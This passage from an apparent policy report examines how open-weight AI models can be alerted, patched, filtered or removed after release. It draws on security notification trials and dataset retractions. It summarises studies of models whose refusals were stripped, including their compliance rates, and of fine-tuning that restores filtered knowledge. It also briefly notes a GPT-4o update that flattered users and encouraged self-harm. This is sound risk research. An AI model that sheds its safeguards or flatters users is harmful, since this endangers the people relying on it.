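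The researchers leave open whether better documentation reduces misuse. They suggest comparing misuse rates between well and poorly documented models, and running experiments with developers. One experiment would give developers the same model and task, such as building a chatbot for a clinic. Half would get today's card and half the safety card, and the researchers would count how many in each group added a filter or repeated the safety tests after fine-tuning. Because every developer would receive a card, the experiment could not show how many would read one unprompted.

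### Alerts about defects: evidence from internet security

Nobody seems to have published a trial of defect alerts sent to users of open-weight models. The nearest evidence comes from internet security, where researchers can scan for machines with a known flaw, write to a random selection of their operators, and scan again to see who has fixed it. All the repair rates below come from that field.

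In April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in common encryption software that let attackers read private data from a server's memory. About three weeks later, many servers still had it. Researchers found 4,648 email contacts for the networks responsible for these servers and split the contacts at random into two groups. They emailed the first group on 28 April and the second nine days later, so the second group served as the control until then.

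After eight days, 39.5 per cent of the first group had fixed at least one server, compared with 26.8 per cent of the second, so the alert had added 12.7 percentage points. The second group caught up after it received its message too, and both groups reached about 57 per cent within a couple of weeks.

The email made a large difference even though the world's press had already covered Heartbleed. In a small survey, all 17 operators who answered already knew about the flaw and had taken some action, but some had missed particular machines or did not control them directly. This suggests that the email helped by listing the servers that were still vulnerable. The developer of an open-weight model usually can't provide a list of the affected machines, so a general announcement that "version 2 has a defect" may do much less.

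*You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) tested who should receive an alert and how much detail it should contain. It covered three problems: industrial control systems exposed to the internet, firewalls with gaps in their newer settings, and servers that attackers were using to flood other machines with traffic. Some network operators received a short message, some a short message with a link, and some a detailed message. For others, the researchers wrote to national computer emergency teams or asked the American team, US-CERT, to pass the information on. Control groups received no warning, except in the firewall test, where the researchers felt obliged to warn everyone and so used repairs from the previous 25 days as the baseline.

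Detailed messages sent straight to operators worked best. After two weeks, three times as many of these operators as in the control group had fixed at least one control system, and 2.4 times as many had fixed a firewall. But at most 18 per cent of them had fixed anything, and many of those had fixed only some of their machines. Alerts about the traffic-flooding servers had no significant effect, perhaps because their operators had already ignored earlier alerts.

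The route a notice took made a large difference. Operators whose details were sent to US-CERT did no better than the control group, and Li and colleagues suspect that US-CERT never forwarded the information. Detailed messages did better than short ones in the first days, but the difference was not statistically significant. Translating alerts into German or Dutch seemed to make them less effective, and some recipients thought a translated message from an American university was a scam. Sending a second alert a month later had no effect.

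### Where the alerts got lost

Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, in *Hey, You Have a Problem*, followed alerts through more stages. In January 2016 they randomly divided 44,790 vulnerable websites into five equal groups. Four groups each got alerts through a different channel, with reminders after two and four weeks, and the fifth got none. Most of the sites had known flaws in the publishing software WordPress, for which updates already existed. The other 925 had site-specific flaws that their owners probably didn't know about.

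| Channel | WordPress sites fixed | Sites with unknown flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard addresses, such as webmaster@ | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| The domain's registered owner | 26.5% | 11.4% |
| The hosting provider | 25.8% | 8.6% |
| Emergency teams and security groups | 25.9% | 16.8% |
| No alert | 23.3% | 2.2% |

For WordPress, the alerts raised the repair rate by only about 2.5 percentage points on average, because nearly a quarter of the owners updated their software anyway. A before-and-after study without a control group would have attributed all of those updates to the alerts. For the unknown flaws, the alerts raised the repair rate from 2.2 to 12.6 per cent. Those groups had only 185 sites each. One supplier made nine of the repairs by correcting a shared piece of code, but without those nine the rate would still be about 11 per cent.

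A defect in an AI model could resemble either case. If the developer has already released a better version that most deployers will adopt anyway, an alert may add little. If the defect is hidden and no replacement is coming, few deployers will act without an alert.

The main failure was in delivery. Stock and colleagues sent 35,832 reports, and recipients opened 2,064 of them, or 5.8 per cent. About 40 per cent of the opened reports led to a fix. Multiplying the two gives

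0.058 × 0.40 = 0.023

or 2.3 per cent of all the sites, which is close to the extra 2.5 points for WordPress. The match is partly luck, since some owners who opened a report would have updated anyway and others may have acted without opening it. Still, it suggests that doubling the number of people reached would help much more than polishing the text.

Half of the WordPress messages to standard addresses bounced. Intermediaries were easier to reach but often did nothing. The five largest hosting providers that the researchers reached, which were responsible for 2,082 sites, opened none of the reports. Ten of the 18 national emergency teams that replied did not open any either. One provider threatened to sue the researchers' university, and others told customers that their sites would go offline unless they fixed the flaws quickly. Anyone who asks AI hosting companies to forward an alert should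 first find out what they will do with it.

*Make notifications great again* (2017) reports similar trouble finding contacts for the servers that translate website names into network addresses. Operators who received a message were significantly more likely to repair their servers. Writing to the operators worked slightly better than writing to their customers, even though the customers had more reason to care. Messages that offered a demonstration of the flaw worked no better than plain text, and few recipients watched it. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) reports that contact details were still a problem.

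Notices probably work better when the sender already has a relationship with the recipient. An earlier study of 760,935 website hijackings, discussed by Stock and colleagues, found that more than 75 per cent of owners cleaned up their sites when Google could message them through its service for webmasters, compared with 43.4 per cent when Google only put a warning in its search results. The owners were not randomly assigned, and those who register with Google may look after their sites better, so the messages may not explain the whole gap. Many people who deploy open models have comparable accounts with Hugging Face or cloud companies.

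### Retractions that few people noticed

Security researchers could tell each operator exactly what was wrong, but people who withdraw AI training data have often been much less clear. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) studied what happened to two image collections that their creators withdrew in 2019 after criticism over privacy. These were MS-Celeb-1M (photographs of faces) and DukeMTMC (camera footage for tracking people).

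Researchers kept using both MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC. Peng and colleagues sampled 20 per cent of the papers that cited the datasets and, among those published in 2020, counted 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC. Most of these uses were through derivatives, such as smaller or relabelled versions. The full MS-Celeb-1M dataset was still available from two archives, and 20 software projects still offered models trained on it.

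The creators had also never clearly asked people to stop using the datasets. Microsoft told a journalist that it had taken MS-Celeb-1M down because "the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the rules on research ethics, but not through an official channel. The websites then showed filler text or an error message. A student who found a derivative in 2020 could easily have missed the retraction.

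The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many researchers a clear retraction would have stopped. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects still using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with the 21 that Peng and colleagues had found. The lower count could mean that use declined, or that the later search, which relied on Google, missed some projects.

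This evidence is more relevant to open-weight models than the security trials are, because people copy and modify data files much as they do model weights. It suggests that a developer who withdraws a model should give the reason, tell people to stop using it, name the known derivatives, and leave the notice where the download used to be instead of a blank page.

### Not knowing who has a copy

The researchers in the security trials could find vulnerable machines by scanning the internet, but nobody can scan for a model on a private laptop or inside a company's network. The non-profit Partnership on AI notes in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* that hosting sites enforce their rules through user logins, which cover people who upload models better than people who download them.

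A developer can still identify some deployers. Companies that rent out access to a model usually advertise it. People who post a derivative on Hugging Face have an account there, and a developer can ask for an email address before each download. But a contact list built from these sources leaves out anyone who got the file from a mirror site or a colleague, and it includes people who downloaded the model but never used it.

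The gap limits what even a good alert can achieve. Suppose 10,000 operators each run one copy of a defective model, and the developer has contact details for 2,000 of them. If an alert raises the correction rate among those 2,000 by 12 percentage points, about as much as in the Heartbleed trial, 240 more copies are corrected, or 2.4 per cent of the total. The developer could measure the 12-point rise but couldn't calculate the 2.4 per cent, because nobody would know how many copies exist.

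Alternatively, the software that loads a model could compare the file with a public list of defective versions and show an alert if it finds a match. This would reach careless users whom the developer can't identify. It would miss computers that never go online. It would also miss fine-tuned derivatives unless someone had listed them, because their weights differ from the original's. Someone who wants to misuse the model could switch the alert off.

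Public alerts also inform attackers. After the Heartbleed announcement, people began scanning for vulnerable servers within 22 hours, well before many operators had repaired theirs. A developer can sometimes limit the damage from a software flaw by telling the largest operators first. Telling them first would also make sense for a model defect that outsiders could exploit, such as a hidden phrase that makes a company's chatbot reveal customer data. It would not help if the defect were a missing safeguard, because the people who want to exploit it can keep their own copies of the model.

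### Warnings aimed at misusers

The evidence on deterrent warnings also comes from another field, crime prevention. In *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users Attempting to Access "Barely Legal" Pornography*, Prichard and colleagues set up a fake website and advertised it to young men. Those who clicked either went straight to the entrance or first saw one of several warnings, chosen at random. Nearly three-quarters of the men who saw no warning tried to enter, compared with about half of those who read that the material might be illegal or that police could trace them.

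That is a large effect for a one-sentence warning. But the trial measured only a single click, so a man who turned back might have found a similar site the same evening. The advertised material was also probably legal and the visitors were merely curious, so people who have already decided to break the law may be harder to discourage.

Collier and colleagues (2019) studied actual offences in *Booting the Booters*. "Booter" services attack a website or an online gamer for a small fee, and many of their customers are teenagers. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency ran Google adverts telling young people in Britain who searched for these services that such attacks are illegal. During those months, the number of attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets continued to rise. The researchers found no consistent effect from well-publicised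 court cases.

The two countries may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial. However, it covers about six months of real behaviour rather than one click. The adverts kept running throughout, so the result doesn't show that a single warning has a lasting effect.

Both kinds of warning had advantages that a developer of open weights lacks. They appeared just as someone was about to act, in a place that person had to pass through, and they made it believable that the police could find out. A hosted service could honestly threaten detection, but someone who runs a downloaded model at home knows that the developer can't see them, so the same threat on a download page will probably sound empty.

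The booter adverts might still be worth copying for some misuse of image models. Many people who make fake sexual images of classmates presumably search for a tool first, and some may not realise that they are committing a crime. An advert could tell them so even if the tool runs on their own computer. Adverts are much less likely to deter someone trying to make a biological weapon, who already knows that it is illegal. A detailed warning about a model's biological weapons risk might even help them choose which model to use.

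### A trial with known deployers

Defect alerts are the easiest notices to test properly, because a developer will eventually have a real one to send. The trial would start with a list of organisations known to run the model, including hosting companies, registered business users and developers of derivative models. If the defect is minor, half could get the alert at once and the rest a week later, as in the Heartbleed trial. If it is serious, everyone should get the alert immediately, and the researchers should vary only the channel or the wording.

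A simple test would send half of the alerts by email and half through the deployer's account with a hosting site. Within each half, some deployers would get a general announcement, and others would get a message that names the affected file and explains how to check for it and correct it. Hennig, Veit and colleagues used a similar design for compromised German websites in *I believe it’s incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam*, with three senders and three ways of framing the message, because earlier findings on senders and framing were often inconsistent. With 581 sites, or about 65 for each combination, they could detect only large differences between individual combinations.

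The researchers should assign each organisation as a whole to one version. In Stock and colleagues' trial, an administrator who received an alert about one site also repaired several others. Such repairs can make a control group look better than it should.

The trial needs to measure whether recipients correct the defect, because opening an email doesn't protect anyone. For a publicly available service, researchers could send a harmless question that the defective and corrected versions answer differently, and repeat it every day for a month. For a derivative on Hugging Face, they could check whether its author has replaced the file or added a warning. Organisations with private deployments would have to report their own status, which is less reliable, so researchers should keep those results separate. Deployers should agree to the checks when they register, because one hosting provider threatened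 legal action over similar ones. The researchers should also record whether an organisation corrected all of its copies or only one, because a single repaired server counts as a success in the Heartbleed figures.

A trial needs more deployers to detect a smaller effect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 26.8 to 39.5 per cent, as in the Heartbleed trial, researchers would need about 215 deployers in each group. To detect a rise from 23.3 to 25.8 per cent, as with WordPress, they would need about 4,650. The difference between two wordings is likely to be closer to the smaller of these effects, since Li and colleagues could not detect a difference between long and short messages with more than 400 operators in each group. Few developers know of so many deployers, so a hosting site that sends alerts for hundreds of models would be better placed to run the trial and combine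 the results.

Even then, the list would include only deployers who had registered, and they are probably more careful than average. Researchers could get some idea of the difference by comparing deployers who signed up voluntarily with public services found by searching. Neither group is likely to include anyone planning to misuse the model.

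## Testing patches and replacement versions

An alert about a defect helps only if the recipient can fix it, usually by installing a patch. A patch protects a copy of the model if the operator hears about it, installs it and doesn't undo it, on purpose or by accident.

Suppose that news of a patch reaches the operators of 60 per cent of copies, half of those operators install it, and 90 per cent of those who install it keep it. If each operator runs one copy, the protected share is

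0.60 × 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.27

or 27 per cent. An assessor has to measure each rate among the copies that passed the previous step. If a developer announces that "half of operators installed the patch" and means half of all operators, the answer is 0.50 × 0.90, or 45 per cent.

The 27 per cent also does not account for the time before the patch existed. If the model circulates for four months first, the patch can protect those copies for only eight of the first 12 months. Even if everyone who installs the patch does so on the first day, it covers only 18 per cent of the time that copies are in use that year. One copy at a hosting company may also serve thousands of customers, so the protected 27 per cent could account for most of the model's use or very little of it.

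### Why the figure collapses for misusers

Someone who wants a dangerous capability will keep the unpatched model. Suppose 90 per cent of determined misusers hear about a patch, 1 per cent of those who hear about it install it by mistake, and half of those who install it keep it. Then 0.90 × 0.01 × 0.50, or 0.45 per cent, of determined misusers end up using the patched model. Better publicity would hardly help, because reaching every misuser would raise that share only to 0.5 per cent.

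In the worked example, a patch that removed the whole capability from 0.45 per cent of misusers' copies from the day of release would prevent 1.4 of the 305.4 units of exposure that publishing created. The same patch could still be well worth having against accidents, where it might realistically reach 27 per cent of copies.

Replacing a model file can still give some protection against people who decide to misuse the model after the replacement. They get the patched version by default, and someone acting on impulse may not look for the old one. How well this works depends partly on whether hosting sites have taken the old file down.

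### No channel for updates

Hosted models are easy to correct. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, which nobody could have recalled in the same way.

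Software on people's own machines is harder to correct than a hosted service, but phones and browsers can usually fetch security updates automatically. Open-weight models have no general equivalent. The closest is when a program downloads a model from Hugging Face by name, because it may receive a replacement file the next time it downloads. But Hugging Face advises developers to tie their programs to one exact version to avoid unexpected changes, a sensible precaution that also keeps patches out. A company that has saved the weights on its own server may never contact Hugging Face again.

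Compressed copies are separate files, often made by people with no connection to the developer. Correcting the original model doesn't correct these copies, so somebody has to compress the corrected version and upload it. Fine-tuned derivatives are even harder to correct, because their makers usually have to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected model, which costs money and requires training data they may no longer have.

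Many makers probably won't update their models after release. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) found that 71 per cent of models on the site had fewer than five commits, which are recorded changes to a model's files or description. Automatic uploads during training inflated the count for some of the others. The figure is three years old, but it suggests that people often do little to maintain a model once they have uploaded it.

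Flaws spread through ordinary software as well. Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025) traced 180 known flaws through 13,486 software packages that people use with language models in *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*. A critical flaw affected an average of 142 packages at the second layer of dependence and 238 at the third. But each package lists the others it needs, so a repair can often spread the same way. A fine-tuned model contains its own altered copy of the original weights, so a repair to the original model does not reach it automatically.

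A smaller patch would be easier to distribute. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) proposes a short learned addition that the user places in front of the model's input, without changing the weights. The patch improved safety about as much as a common kind of add-on with roughly 200 times as many parameters. A developer could send such a patch to everyone within minutes, which might raise the installation rate among careless users, but misusers would leave it out.

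### Version labels

An operator also has to know which version they have. In *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024) studied 52,227 language models and found that Hugging Face had no official system of version numbers. In a sample of 384 names, they counted 148 naming patterns, and only about 5 per cent of the names included a version. When uploaders did use version numbers, the difference between a major version and a minor one was largely arbitrary.

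Of the changes to weight files, 40.87 per cent appeared in neither the model's name nor its documentation. Two people could download a model under the same name a week apart and unknowingly receive different weights. The researchers detected these changes by comparing the files' hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents and change whenever the contents do. They couldn't tell how much each change affected the model's behaviour, so some of the unlabelled changes may have been trivial.

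Uploaders also often put a new release in a new repository, the site's term for a model's page and files, instead of updating the old one. For a patch, a new repository makes the change visible, but programs that fetch the model by its old name will keep loading the defective version. Overwriting the old file delivers the patch to those programs, but their operators may not notice the change.

The 52,227 models came from only 299 base models, an average of about 175 each. A defect in a popular base model could therefore affect hundreds of others. These are often hard to identify by name, since only 17 per cent of the variants had names that showed how their makers had produced them.

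### Flawed models in use

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how flawed models spread. The researchers searched other people's code and models for 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had publicly flagged. The flaws are in the files and software rather than in what the models say, and most concern files that can run hidden code on the computer that loads them. The study therefore provides no direct evidence about dangerous answers, but it shows how far a flawed model can spread despite a public warning.

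| Where the researchers looked | What they found |
|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 of the flagged models (22.1%), in 5,040 projects |
| Applications hosted on Hugging Face | 657 flagged models (3.9%), in 1,239 applications |
| Derivatives | 419 fine-tuned from 136 flagged models |
| Derivatives also flagged | 43 |

The Safetensors file format is an existing fix, because it can't carry hidden code in the way the older format can. But of the 24 models that people had fine-tuned from one flagged text classifier, only four had moved to Safetensors. Protect AI had not scanned most of the 24, so the 43 flagged derivatives in the table are probably an undercount.

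Nguyen and colleagues also examined how programs loaded the flagged models. They found 533 places where a program opened a risky file in a way that could let hidden code run. In 261 of those, the programmer had switched off an available safeguard or failed to switch it on. None of the recurring code patterns checked where the model came from or whether anyone had altered it.

The study is a snapshot, so its numbers aren't patch rates and can't show how many projects dropped a model after the warning. Some of the code may belong to projects that nobody runs any more, and the model that appeared most often was a tiny one made for software tests. Still, four out of 24 is a discouraging result for a fix that only requires saving the file in another format. A patch that requires new fine-tuning would be much more work for the same people.

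### Borrowed evidence from software updates

No one seems to have measured how many operators install a safety patch for an open-weight model, so an assessor has to rely on evidence from other software. In the security trials described in the previous section, about 57 per cent of alerted operators made any repair for Heartbleed, and at most 18 per cent did for exposed control systems and firewalls. All of these operators had a repair available, and most had a strong interest in their own security. A model patch may instead protect people other than the operator, who then has less reason to install it quickly.

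Models also seem to change less often than the software around them. In *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) examined 323 open-source projects that use pre-trained models. They compared 2,814 pairs of consecutive releases and recorded whether the project had changed its models or its software libraries (packages of ready-made code).

| | Models | Libraries |
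|---|---|---|
| Pairs of releases with any change | 14.4% | 38.1% |
| Additions, as a share of all changes | 88.6% | 37.6% |
| Removals | 8.3% | 23.1% |
| Replacements by a different model or library | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Version updates | Not measured | 38.9% |

Projects mostly added models and left the old ones in place. Of 1,426 changes to models, only 44 replaced one model with another. If a developer releases a fix as a new model under a new name, projects may therefore add it without removing the old one.

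The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because it counts library version updates but would miss a model file that changed under the same name. Removals are a fairer comparison, and the gap there is even wider. Of the projects' release lines (separate series of versions), 8 per cent ever dropped a model, while 35 per cent dropped a library.

Banyongrakkul and colleagues also found the developers' reasons for 328 of the changes to models, and sorted these reasons into 20 categories, such as a need for new functions or faster tests. None of the categories is a safety or security fix. Developers may not care about such fixes, or hardly anyone may have offered them one.

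If operators install model patches only 14.4/38.1 as often as software updates, the 50 per cent installation rate in the opening example falls to 19 per cent, and the protected share falls from 27 to 10 per cent. This adjustment is crude because the ratio covers changes of every kind. The 10 per cent is therefore not a forecast, but it is a reason to test a low figure as well as an optimistic one.

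### Models without their safeguards

The last term in the calculation, the share of patched copies that stay patched, depends on how hard the patch is to undo. Many patches would strengthen a model's refusals, which people routinely remove from open models.

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, collected 8,608 Hugging Face repositories whose names, tags or descriptions suggested that somebody had removed or weakened a model's safeguards. Their recorded downloads totalled 43.1 million, compared with 38.4 million for one popular Qwen model. He gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the modified models and to five ordinary ones. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0 per cent of the requests, compared with 19.2 per cent for the ordinary models.

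The difference is too large to be explained by the small sample, though the exact figures are less certain. One ordinary model, a DeepSeek derivative, complied with 39 per cent of requests, while the other four averaged about 14 per cent. "Compliance" includes partial answers, and some requests covered content that Chinese rules restrict but other countries' laws may allow. For clearly harmful instructions, such as writing scripts for online fraud, compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75 per cent. The smaller modified models complied about as often as the larger ones, so someone misusing a model doesn't need expensive hardware to avoid refusals.

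The test measured whether a model would answer, but a model that answers can still give bad advice. In the exposure formula, *c* is the capability a model adds. Sokhansanj showed that safeguards do little to reduce *c* once someone has removed them, but he didn't measure how large *c* was.

Newer counts are higher. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) found 12,360 repositories connected with removing safeguards between January 2024 and early March 2026. They included 3,471 original modified models and 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 for each original. Producers made about 89 originals a month until a tool released in late 2025 automated much of the work. Over the next four and a half months, the rate rose to about 338 a month.

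WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports similar growth for one type of safety-stripped model, from about 600 on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 6,000 in May 2026. The counts of 8,608 and 12,360 come from different search terms, so the difference between them isn't a growth rate. Sokhansanj's terms included "roleplay", which probably caught some models with their safeguards intact. 10a Labs used an AI model to sort its results, and no person checked them.

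*Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026, so the 12,360 safety-stripped models are just under 0.5% of the total. That share is a poor measure of risk, because anyone who wants a safety-stripped model needs only one good copy.

Some people want uncensored models for legitimate reasons. WYSU mentions cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. It also mentions a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended such models, and classed a quarter of them as malicious by design. The rest could be used for legitimate or harmful purposes.

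A misuser may not need to undo a patch that adds refusals, because somebody else may already have published a version of the patched model with the refusals removed.

Users can also undo a patch by accident. A hospital that installs a corrected model and then fine-tunes it on its own records may bring the defect back, even though its operators would truthfully report that they had installed the patch.

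### Safeguards built in before release

If a model never learned the dangerous material, it doesn't need training to refuse requests for it, so users have no refusal training to remove. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by filtering biology texts out of the training data and training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch.

Their filter first searched every document for terms from a list drawn from papers on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 per cent of the total, went straight into the training data. A small AI classifier then checked which of the rest were really about the hazardous topics. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

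The researchers compared two versions of the filter. The stronger one did not use the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, which came to 8.4 per cent of the main training data. The weaker one filtered the main data in the same way but used the classifier in the final phase of training, which reduced the share removed in that phase from 9.4 to 5.0 per cent. Both discarded many harmless documents because the researchers preferred that to missing dangerous ones.

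The researchers tested the models on questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. The public version of the test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, so they removed questions that a model could guess from the options alone. On the hardest version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no visible loss of general knowledge.

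O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on relevant text. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). In earlier studies, safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Training on harmless data, in this case Wikipedia articles, also quickly disabled the added safeguards, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. A hospital's fine-tuning would therefore be much less likely to undo filtering than to undo added safeguards.

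The longest attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which a professional team could easily exceed. The study doesn't show whether the resistance would hold after ten times as much training, and the models it tested were small and fairly weak by 2026 standards.

Filtering failed in a more basic way when the researchers supplied the missing information at the time of use. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the summary with each question. Another safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal handling of such text, could prevent this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the information.

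O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could read it without a model. That is true of a single fact in a clear summary, but it is less reassuring if the person has 50 technical papers and needs help understanding and combining them, which a capable model might do well.

### Where filtering works, and what it costs

Filtering seems to work best when the dangerous knowledge belongs to a broad technical field that the developer can remove. In a review of the research, Casper and colleagues conclude that it works poorly for simple tendencies such as toxic language and for some narrow scientific topics. They also cite Wallace and colleagues' finding that one version of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. Filtering out hacking knowledge is an open problem because attacking a system takes much the same knowledge as defending it.

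In several 2026 studies, researchers tried to make the missing knowledge harder to restore. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. In tests on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models. This is encouraging because the models people worry about are far larger than the ones researchers can afford to train repeatedly.

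Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained a model against the unwanted subject while it was still learning everything else. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. With a model of one billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to restore the lost ability as after filtering alone. That could stop a hobbyist, but a well-funded group might pay for the extra training. The method also has a drawback, since a model that resists learning medicine would be little use to a hospital.

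It is less clear whether these results carry over to specialised biology models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The makers of Evo 2, one such model, trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Later researchers improved some of its hazardous abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes, as *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes. Nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done, so the filter may still have helped. To test the effect of filtering on protein models, the 2026 study trains them at several sizes with different amounts of filtering, then measures how much computing power it takes to recover the lost ability.

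Developers have to filter training data before they train a model, so filtering can't repair a model that is already public. A filtered version released later is just another replacement that people may not adopt. But if the first published version was trained on filtered data, every copy has the protection, including those held by misusers.

Suppose that, in the exposure example, filtering halves the added capability for untrained people and skilled individuals, while organised groups restore all of it. Publishing then creates 155.4 units of exposure (120 + 30 + 5.4) instead of 305.4. Filtering prevents 150 units, compared with 1.4 for the patch that misusers ignored, but the remaining exposure is still far more than the 0.6 units left by withholding.

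Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer of closed models could offer a filtered version to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. They think restoring the missing knowledge would be fairly cheap for the developer but still quite expensive for an attacker. The developer of an open-weight model could do something similar by publishing the filtered weights and keeping the fully capable version on a hosted service.

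### What to log

A patch can fail because it doesn't work or because nobody uses it, so a test has to measure both effectiveness and uptake. Before release, the developer should measure how often the old and new versions fail on the same set of fresh prompts. The developer should also check whether the new version is worse at ordinary tasks, since operators who lose performance have a reason to return to the old one. These tests should be repeated on compressed copies and on copies with some harmless fine-tuning, because many people will use the patched model in those forms.

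| What to log after release | Why |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the defective and corrected files, and of known copies and derivatives | Names and version numbers are unreliable |
| Dates of the defect's discovery, the patch's release and every check | Exposure continues until the operator installs the patch |
| How many operators the developer reached, how many installed the patch and how many kept it | A single uptake figure doesn't show which step failed |
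| Roughly how much use each copy gets | One hosting company may matter more than 1,000 hobbyists |
| Results of repeat checks after one and three months, with reasons for any reversal | Operators may go back to the old file or fine-tune the patch away |
| Copies whose status is unknown | Leaving them out makes uptake look better than it is |

Download counts can't replace these records, because they are a poor guide to how many copies are in use. *The ATOM Report* (2026) still finds that downloads follow the same broad trends as other data on use, so a steady shift in downloads from the old version to the new one would be an encouraging sign. But Hugging Face counts downloads by repository, so if the developer overwrites the old file, both versions share one count and it can't show the shift.

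A developer can estimate patch uptake among the copies it can find by checking a random sample. A sample of about 300 would estimate an uptake of 27 per cent to within five percentage points either way, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Uptake among the copies it cannot find is much harder to estimate. Suppose the developer can locate only 2,000 of 10,000 copies, and 27 per cent of those, or 540, have the patch. Total uptake is 5.4 per cent if none of the other 8,000 copies has the patch, and 85.4 per cent if all of them do. A larger sample of the 2,000 would not narrow that range. When comparing the patch with withholding the model, an assessor should use a figure near the bottom of the range unless there is evidence about the missing copies, because operators who are hard to find are also hard to tell about a patch.

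## Testing removal from hosting sites

A corrected model does little for new users while the defective one is still easy to download. Deleting the old file from its hosting site doesn't make it illegal to publish, but some people who don't yet have a copy may give up when they can't find it in the usual place. The value of removal depends on how many people give up.

### Who can have a file removed

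The hosting site decides most cases under its own rules, and it may apply them unevenly. Hugging Face deleted several models that imitated Xi Jinping singing but kept similar models of Joe Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*.

A developer can delete its own page, ask a site to delete other people's copies for breaching the licence, or change its terms. In July 2025 Stability AI, which makes the image model Stable Diffusion, prohibited sexually explicit uses. The model-sharing site Civitai then withdrew the company's core models from its image generator, according to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025).

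A court can order removal where a law covers the file, but lawmakers have focused on images rather than the models that make them. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including AI-made ones. When Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* appeared in 2026, neither the US nor Britain had a ban in force on distributing tools that make such images, though Britain had passed one.

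Payment companies can't delete anything themselves, but they can threaten a site's income.

| What removal could change | Effect | What can reverse the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Search visibility | The model disappears from the site's search results | An outside index that links to copies |
| Ease of use | The site's own tools stop offering the model, and programs that fetch it by name fail | A copy at a new address |
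| New downloads | They stop at that page | Copies on other sites |
| Copies people already hold | None | |

Removing a model from hosting sites lowers the chance that people who don't yet have a usable copy will obtain one (*p* in the exposure formula). It doesn't change what the model can do.

### Civitai before the ban

The best natural experiment concerns models that imitate real people. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) collected the records of every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439 models, which had been downloaded 14,908,183 times since November 2022. Four-fifths were LoRAs, small add-on files that teach an image model a particular face or style. Training a LoRA of a new person took as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a good home computer.

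The researchers also labelled by hand 15,349 variants of two popular image models on Civitai and Hugging Face. More than 2,000 of these variants imitated a real person, and 96 per cent of those targeted women. Only about 200 were on Hugging Face.

The study measures availability rather than abuse, because the researchers generated no images and couldn't see what downloaders did with the models. Uploaders tagged only 14.5 per cent of the celebrity models "sexy", and far fewer "nude". But Civitai's rules at the time allowed models of real people and forbade sexual images of them, so uploaders had a reason not to disclose a sexual purpose.

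### The ban and the re-uploads

In April 2025 Civitai stopped creators from earning money on content that showed real people and made that content harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. On 22 May it banned all models and images of real people, whether sexual or not. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) cites the Take It Down Act and the EU's AI Act. The more immediate reason it gives is that payment companies Civitai was negotiating with required the change, which had to be complete that week. A rival site, Tensor.Art, restricted similar models under the same pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

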